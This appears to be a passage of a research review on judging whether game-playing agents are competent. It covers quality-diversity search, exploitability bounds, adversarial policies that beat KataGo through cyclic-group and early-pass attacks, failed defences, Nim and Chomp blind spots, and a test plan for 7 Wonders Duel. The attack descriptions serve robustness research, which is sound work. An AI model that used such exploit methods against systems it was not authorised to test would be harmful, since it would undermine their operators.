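Quality-diversity methods look for many different solutions, each good of its kind. One of the main algorithms, MAP-Elites, divides behaviours into cells, keeps the best solution found in each, and changes those solutions to create new candidates. If the cells are defined by the number of lamps a player lights, a nine-lamp player survives even though it usually loses, because it competes only with other nine-lamp players. A small change can then turn it into a ten-lamp player. The losses from failed attempts, which steer an ordinary agent away from the strategy, no longer eliminate the intermediate steps.

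Researchers often use these methods to search only one side of a contest, for example to find prompts that make a language model produce harmful text. A newer algorithm, GAME, searches both sides. It evolves a varied set of players for one side against fixed opponents, chooses some of them as opponents for the other side, and then switches. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing those opponents. Their preferred method plays the candidates in a tournament and groups them by which opponents they do well or badly against. In Pong, a cat-and-mouse game and a pursuer-evader game, choosing opponents from tournament results produced stronger and more varied players than the original method did.

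Anne and colleagues contrast this with self-play, which searches for the most robust strategy instead of every way to beat a given opponent. Quality-diversity methods are therefore promising for finding strategies that self-play neglects, but the three test games are much simpler than 7 Wonders Duel. The results also depend on how the algorithm measures difference. If it compares players only by the games they win, it can't distinguish a nine-lamp player from any other player that loses to everyone, and keeping the nine-lamp player has no benefit.

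### Finding a strategy nobody has named

The remedies differ most in how much people must know about the missing strategy before training starts.

| Remedy | What people must supply | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for each step | The steps of the strategy | The agent may collect bonuses instead of winning |
| Potential-based shaping | A score for promising positions | The score can influence style in a limited run |
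| Easier versions of the game | The obstacle to remove | The agent may learn habits that fail in the real game |
| Starts from human analysis | Positions close to the strategy | Other parts of the game get less practice |
| Human games | Examples of the strategy | The agent may stay close to human play |
| Reward randomisation | A list of events to reward | Many altered games teach nothing useful |
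| Quality-diversity methods | A way to tell behaviours apart | Some of the variety may be irrelevant |
| Regret-guided starts | Nothing about the strategy | Accurate predictions can hide a missed win |
| Many more games | Nothing about the strategy | The cost can be very high |

Needing to know a strategy in advance is hardly a problem when it is described in the rules. Under the rules of 7 Wonders Duel, a player who collects six different scientific symbols wins the game. A potential that rises with the number of different symbols would be easy to write and would give the value network early information about incomplete sets. ZeusAI's rule-based opening games gave a vaguer hint, because one of the policies sought green cards without looking for different symbols. Games that start with four different symbols already collected would give more direct practice.

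Such targeted help could not have been used to find box surfing in hide-and-seek, because the researchers didn't know it was possible. Reward randomisation and quality-diversity methods could in principle have found it if people had thought to reward or record the movement of boxes while agents stood on them. A more general measure, such as how far boxes move, might also lead to it, but would produce many other kinds of box movement too. Count-based exploration had a similar problem in that game, because its results depended on how the researchers defined a state.

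Random exploration can shorten the wait, but only up to a point. In early training of OpenAI Five, a moderate reward for keeping the policy's entropy high worked best. Without this reward the agent learned more slowly, and with too much of it the agent acted so randomly that it did much worse. AlphaZero's root noise has a related limit, because it encourages single unusual moves rather than a series of them.

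Regret-guided starts and longer training require the least knowledge, and both can improve an agent in ways nobody planned. The clearest example of a discovery without a hint is box surfing, which the hide-and-seek agents found through longer self-play alone, though nobody could have predicted how long that would take.

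## How to judge whether an agent plays competently

Paolini and colleagues felt confident that ZeusAI was competent once they could no longer beat it consistently. "Competent" can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The agent beats its makers | The scores, and an outside rating of the makers' own strength |
| The agent beats strong humans | Enough games against several rated players, under stated conditions |
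| No opponent can beat the agent by much | A serious search for the opponent that does best against it |
| The agent plays correctly in every position | An exact solver, applied to all positions or to a fair sample of them |

One of these claims can be true of an agent while another is badly wrong. In the lamp game, an agent that takes a coin on every turn would beat any person who had overlooked the lamps, but it loses every game to an opponent who lights ten. An agent that lights a lamp on every turn can't be beaten in more than half its games, because the best anyone can do is light ten lamps too and leave the result to the dice. But it plays incorrectly if it takes over a game in which each player holds five coins and has five turns left. It goes on lighting useless lamps and loses to anyone who takes one more coin. Its own play never leads to such a position, so ordinary games don't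 reveal the mistake.

### Plateaus and missing strategies

A rating that has stopped rising is weak evidence of competence. The agent may have nothing left to learn, or it may have failed to learn a better strategy because it almost never completes it. In hide-and-seek, a very long plateau ended when the seekers discovered box surfing.

Counting strategies in the agent's games has a similar limitation. If a strategy is absent from 10,000 games, its frequency is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, by the $3/n$ limit for rare successes. That frequency doesn't measure how well the strategy would work if someone played it. The agent that takes coins 90% of the time almost never lights ten lamps, but an opponent who lit ten lamps would beat it almost every time.

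The use of every known win condition is a somewhat better sign of competence, but a missing win condition is stronger evidence against it. Suppose that 95% of competent agents and 60% of incompetent ones use all three of a game's win conditions. These figures are invented, but it seems reasonable for the second to be fairly high, since an agent can win by science against a copy of itself that defends badly. A researcher who starts at 50% should then put the probability of competence at 61% after seeing all three win conditions, and at 11% after seeing that one is missing. Even a missing win condition isn't conclusive, because good opponents may leave no room for it, as with gin in Gin Rummy.

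The check also covers only the strategies that somebody has listed. Go has only one way to win on the board, finishing with more points, and every Go program uses it. Yet the worst known weakness of the strongest programs involves a particular shape of stones that nobody had thought to list.

### Measuring the worst case

Exploitability measures how badly an agent can lose to the opponent best suited to beating it. In a symmetric two-player game, both players have the same options, so two copies of an agent score 0 against each other on average. If moving first is an advantage, swapping seats for half of the games makes the contest symmetric. Let $u(\sigma,\pi)$ be the average result for a player with policy $\sigma$ against a player with policy $\pi$, where a win is +1 and a loss is −1. The exploitability of $\pi$ is

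$$e(\pi) = \max_{\sigma}\ u(\sigma,\pi).$$

The policy that achieves this maximum is called a best response. Exploitability is never negative, because a copy of the agent already scores 0 against it. In the lamp game, exploitability is 1 for the agent that always takes coins and 0 for the agent that always lights lamps.

Calculating exploitability exactly requires going through the whole game tree, which is impossible in large games. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead use reinforcement learning and search to train an opponent that approximates the best response to the agent. Their estimate converged to the true exploitability in small games, and in large games the opponent learned to exploit both weak and strong agents, including an AlphaZero agent.

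An exploiter trained in this way gives only a lower bound. No exploiter can do better than the best response, so its average result is at most $e(\pi)$, and the true figure may be far higher. If an exploiter wins a fraction $w$ of its games and there are no draws, then

$$e(\pi) \ge 2w - 1.$$

If an exploiter wins 75% of its games against the agent, the agent's exploitability is at least 0.5. A win rate of 30% gives a negative lower bound, which is uninformative because exploitability can't be below zero. The exploiter may have failed because the agent is sound or because the winning plan is hard to find, as the ten-lamp plan is against the coin-taking agent.

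### The cyclic attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained exploiters against the strongest KataGo network of the time. Each exploiter played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's network instead of its own. A new network would almost always lose to KataGo, so training began against early KataGo checkpoints and moved on to later ones, then to versions that searched more.

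The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules in use. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

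When they repeated the training against the patched program, they got a very different adversary, which also beat KataGo without the patch.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. If the two colours are about equal, a 97.3% win rate against it means its exploitability at that setting is at least 0.95. The last row is based on only 50 games, so the true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. More search clearly helps KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

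The adversary does not play Go well, and human amateurs beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which Wang and colleagues call a cyclic group. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many opportunities to save the group and still predicts a win with high confidence even after it can no longer do so. Its predicted chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

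One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Players had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before, so years of ordinary use had not tested the program adequately.

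### Why the defences failed

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it won none of 50 games against a version using only 32 visits. But after further training, which took about half as much compute as the original training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against a defended version using 4,096 visits.

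Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. In one, they alternated between training KataGo and training an adversary for nine rounds, with 18% of KataGo's games in each round played against the latest adversary. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

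| Defence | New adversary | Search visits | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Starting positions, December 2023 | Cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Starting positions, May 2024 | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
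| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones as if it could recapture, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids this. All the other attacks in the table are variants of the cyclic attack.

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the cyclic adversary's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 visits. After the nine rounds, the separately trained adversary won almost no games once KataGo searched 4,096 visits. A win rate below 50% gives no positive bound on exploitability, but it can still expose a serious flaw when the adversary plays as badly as these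 do. Tseng and colleagues therefore judge robustness by whether the program makes game-losing blunders that a human wouldn't, how much computation it takes to train an adversary that beats it, and whether extra search overcomes the weakness.

In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. A defended program quickly became good at stopping the particular adversary it had trained against, so if a team repairs a flaw and retests with the same adversary, the program will probably do well whether or not the broader weakness is gone.

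The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same strength and the same way of judging positions gives an agent little reason to explore. This fits the late-discovery problem, but it can't be the whole explanation. KataGo met a great many cyclic attacks during the nine rounds, yet it generalised badly from them and still failed against variants that humans find no harder to handle.

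More recent work has not settled whether the weakness can be removed. Tseng and colleagues' newest network dates from May 2024, so their win rates can't be assumed to hold for the KataGo of 2026. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a thesis from December 2025, still uses the cyclic attack as a leading example of a hidden weakness in a strong agent. It also describes MADRID, a method that uses a quality-diversity search to find game situations in which an agent goes wrong. MADRID does not have to train an exploiter, so it needs less compute.

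### Strength against ordinary opponents

KataGo was always extremely strong against people who played normal Go, and the attacks in these studies don't change that. A match in July 2026 gives an indication of the gap between KataGo and top human players. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 after receiving a two-stone handicap. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* puts the handicap at roughly 18 points and KataGo's time limit at 20 seconds a move.

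Shin won by building territory and, in the second game, by cutting a large group in two. Before the match, he said that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. Afterwards, he wasn't confident that he could beat KataGo consistently even with a two-stone head start. Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, and more thinking time would presumably have helped KataGo, but the gap is probably large if the world's best player needed a head start.

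KataGo beats strong humans, but at the settings tested, an opponent that looks for its weaknesses can beat it by a wide margin. Ordinary strength matters most in a practice partner, but worst-case performance matters more when opponents have time and a reason to study the program, especially since a person can learn the cyclic attack and use it unaided.

### Champions and experts in Nim

In Go, researchers usually can't say which move is correct, so they have to judge an agent by its results. Nim allows a stricter test because the correct move can be calculated. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The correct move depends on the nim-sum, which is the sum of the heap sizes in binary, added without carrying. A player who leaves a nim-sum of zero can always win.

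With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of nine. The two fives cancel, and 1, 3 and 9 are 0001, 0011 and 1001 in binary, which add without carrying to 1011. The player can bring this sum to zero only by reducing the heap of nine to two.

*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) uses Nim to distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result against any opponent from the normal starting position, often by steering the game towards positions it knows. An expert finds a best move in any position that can arise.

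One example has a heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player can win by taking both counters from the larger heap. Every move after that takes exactly one counter, and the opponent moves next with 100 heaps left, so the first player takes the last counter. An agent could become a champion at this game by memorising a single move. But if some of the single counters were already gone, it would have to know whether an odd or even number remained. It should take both counters from the larger heap if the number is even, and only one if it is odd.

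Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on boards with five, six and seven heaps, using 50, 60 and 100 simulations per move.

| Starting heaps | Possible positions | Rating during training | Positions where the value estimate picked the right winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3,840 | Rose quickly | 90% |
| The same plus 11 | 46,080 | Rose more slowly | Over 60% |
| The same plus 11 and 13 | 645,120 | Levelled off after about 420 rounds | About 50%, like a coin toss |

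In seven-heap Nim, the policy's first choice was hardly better than a random move, even though the agent's rating had risen for hundreds of rounds. The rating compared the agent only with its own predecessors, so Zhou and Riis are generous in treating it as a measure of champion-level play. From the opening position, the program failed to find any of the three winning moves after more than four million simulations, so an expert could easily beat it.

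Even the five-heap agent misjudged some positions. In the opening position, it gave the winning move 97.9% of its prior probability. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave 97.4% to a losing move, taking eight counters from the last heap. After about 4.2 million simulations, the search had visited the winning move roughly nine times.

Zhou and Riis found a blind spot in chess too. Leela Chess Zero, an open program based on AlphaZero, missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after examining over a million positions. A traditional search would typically find it almost at once.

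### When exploration is not the problem

The ten-lamp strategy is easy for a network to represent once the agent has seen it succeed, because more lamps are better for a player who intends to light them all. The rule for Nim is much harder to learn because it depends on whether certain totals are odd or even (their parity). A single counter can change a winning position into a losing one. A player who can't see one of the heaps may learn nothing from the others about who is winning, but in chess or Go, part of the board usually gives some indication.

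Networks are known to have trouble learning parity from examples, and self-play makes this worse by mislabelling some positions. If a player in a winning position later makes a mistake and loses, training labels the position as lost. More exploration would give the network more positions to memorise, but not a rule that works for new ones.

Zhou and Riis tested this explanation in two ways on the five-heap board. They replaced the networks with lookup tables, which store each position separately without relying on a rule. The tables eventually reached 80% accuracy, and the policy table was about twice as accurate as the policy network. The value table did no better than the value network, so the tables helped only with choosing moves.

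Another experiment changed the game so that each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, which doesn't involve parity, and the same kind of network learned it within ten rounds. Together, the experiments are good evidence that the network was the main obstacle on this board.

It is less certain that the obstacle applies to networks in general. Zhou and Riis used a small recurrent network that treats the heaps as an ordered list, although their order doesn't matter, and they don't claim that AlphaZero-style programs can never master Nim. In Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, a demonstration of Riis's later work, a network learns much better when it also receives the previous position. It can then learn how to restore a nim-sum of zero after the opponent's last move, which is easier than calculating the whole sum.

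Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tried that idea in Chomp, where it did not help. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it, along with every square below and to the right. The player who has to take the top-left square loses. Kong and colleagues also trained agents for Connect Four and checked the moves in both games with exact solvers.

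On square Chomp boards, the ordinary AlphaZero agent played correctly in the games examined. Square boards have a simple winning strategy: leave only the top row and left column, then copy the opponent's moves from one to the other. Non-square boards have no such simple strategy, and the agent chose a wrong opening move in all 60 games on each of two board sizes. These games came from only three seeds, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent games would be.

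Kong and colleagues then added the solver's recommended moves to the training targets, without changing the search or the self-play.

| Game | Correct moves, ordinary training | Correct moves, with solver's advice | Games without a mistake, with solver's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9×10 | 61% | 95% | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47% | 100% | 60 of 60 |
| Connect Four | 79% | 85% | 0 of 60 |

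The ordinary agents made at least one mistake in every game in all three settings. In Connect Four, the solver ranks faster wins above slower ones, so some of the moves counted as mistakes may still have been winning moves.

On the larger Chomp board, the agent trained with the solver's advice was a champion but not an expert. It made no mistakes in 60 games from the opening, but chose correctly in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random moves. Its improvement over ordinary self-play suggests that self-play had been giving the network poor targets, so the network itself was not the only obstacle in Chomp. However, the method requires a solver, which can already find the best moves without a trained agent.

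### An evaluation plan for three win conditions

Suppose a team plans to train an agent for 7 Wonders Duel and wants to know whether it beats strong humans and whether any opponent can beat it by much. The team could write the following plan before training starts. The numbers are illustrative but large enough to reveal serious weaknesses.

| Part of the plan | Size | Standard set in advance |
|---|---|---|
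| Training runs | Five seeds, 400,000 games each | The team reports every run |
| Chosen starting positions | 100 per win condition, played from both sides | At least 115 wins in 200 games for each |
| Scripted specialists | Three, with 400 games against each | At least 360 wins against each |
| Exploiters | Three per run, each with 15% of the run's computation | The best one wins at most 550 of 1,000 new games |
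| Outside players | Ten, with 20 games each | At least 120 wins in 200 games |

Each starting position should favour one win condition. A set for the scientific victory might begin with one player holding four different symbols and enough resources to build more. The positions should come from human games or a script, because an agent that neglects science would rarely produce them in self-play. The opponent could be a search program with no trained network but much more search time. The agent plays each position twice, once from each side, to test whether it can both achieve the favoured win and prevent it. Winning 115 of 200 games is just enough to be confident that the agent is the better player from such positions.

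Near the end of the last age, once every remaining card is face up, a solver can often find the best move exactly. If the agent made no mistakes in 1,000 varied positions like this, its error rate in similar ones would be below about 0.3%. The team can't test whether the agent plays correctly everywhere, and this is the closest check available.

Each scripted specialist starts from the normal opening and pursues a single win condition. The science specialist has to look for different symbols, not just green cards. Before using a specialist, the team should check that it reliably wins by its chosen condition against an opponent that ignores it, because beating a script that can't carry out its plan doesn't show that an agent can defend. An agent that defends well should beat such predictable opponents easily, so the standard is a 90% win rate.

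These tests can also show which part of a strategy is missing. If the agent wins from positions with four symbols but almost never collects four in normal games, it has probably learned the end of the plan but not the beginning. If it collects the symbols itself but loses to the science specialist, it defends poorly.

The exploiters train against a frozen copy of the agent that uses the same search settings as the agent will in matches. Each exploiter gets 15% of the agent's training compute, close to the 14% that Wang and colleagues used against KataGo. One could start from a random network, one from a copy of the agent, and one from a network trained to imitate the specialists, so that they don't all take equally long to reach a first success. Across the five runs, the exploiters would add 45% to the training compute.

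The exploiter method also needs to be tested. The team can give a copy of the agent a deliberate weakness, for example by forbidding it to take a card that would complete the opponent's six symbols, and see whether an exploiter finds it within the budget. If it doesn't, an exploiter's failure to beat the real agent is very little evidence that the agent plays competently.

The team should choose the best exploiter from one set of games and measure it in another, because the best of many noisy results tends to be partly luck. If the chosen exploiter wins 620 of 1,000 new games, the agent's exploitability is at least about 0.18 after allowing for chance. If it wins 400, the team can report only that three exploiters with a stated budget failed, not that the agent is unexploitable. The team should train new exploiters after any repair to the agent.

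The team reports all five runs because any one of them could pass by luck. Even if all five pass, the 95% confidence interval for the chance that another run would pass extends down to 48%.

The outside players should have independent ratings and should not have helped build the agent. Ten players with 20 games each give a better estimate of the agent's strength than one player with 200, whose habits might happen to suit the agent. Half of the players could study the agent's games beforehand and receive prize money for every win, since people playing casually have little reason to search for an odd weakness. The published result should include the time limits and the agent's search settings.

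The stopping rule fixes the length of training and the number of test games. Each run ends after 400,000 games, and the team tests the last checkpoint, even if an earlier one looked better. If the team stopped training when the first scientific victories appeared, it would be selecting for the sign of competence it wanted to test. Stopping at a plateau is also risky, because the agent may be about to discover a new strategy.
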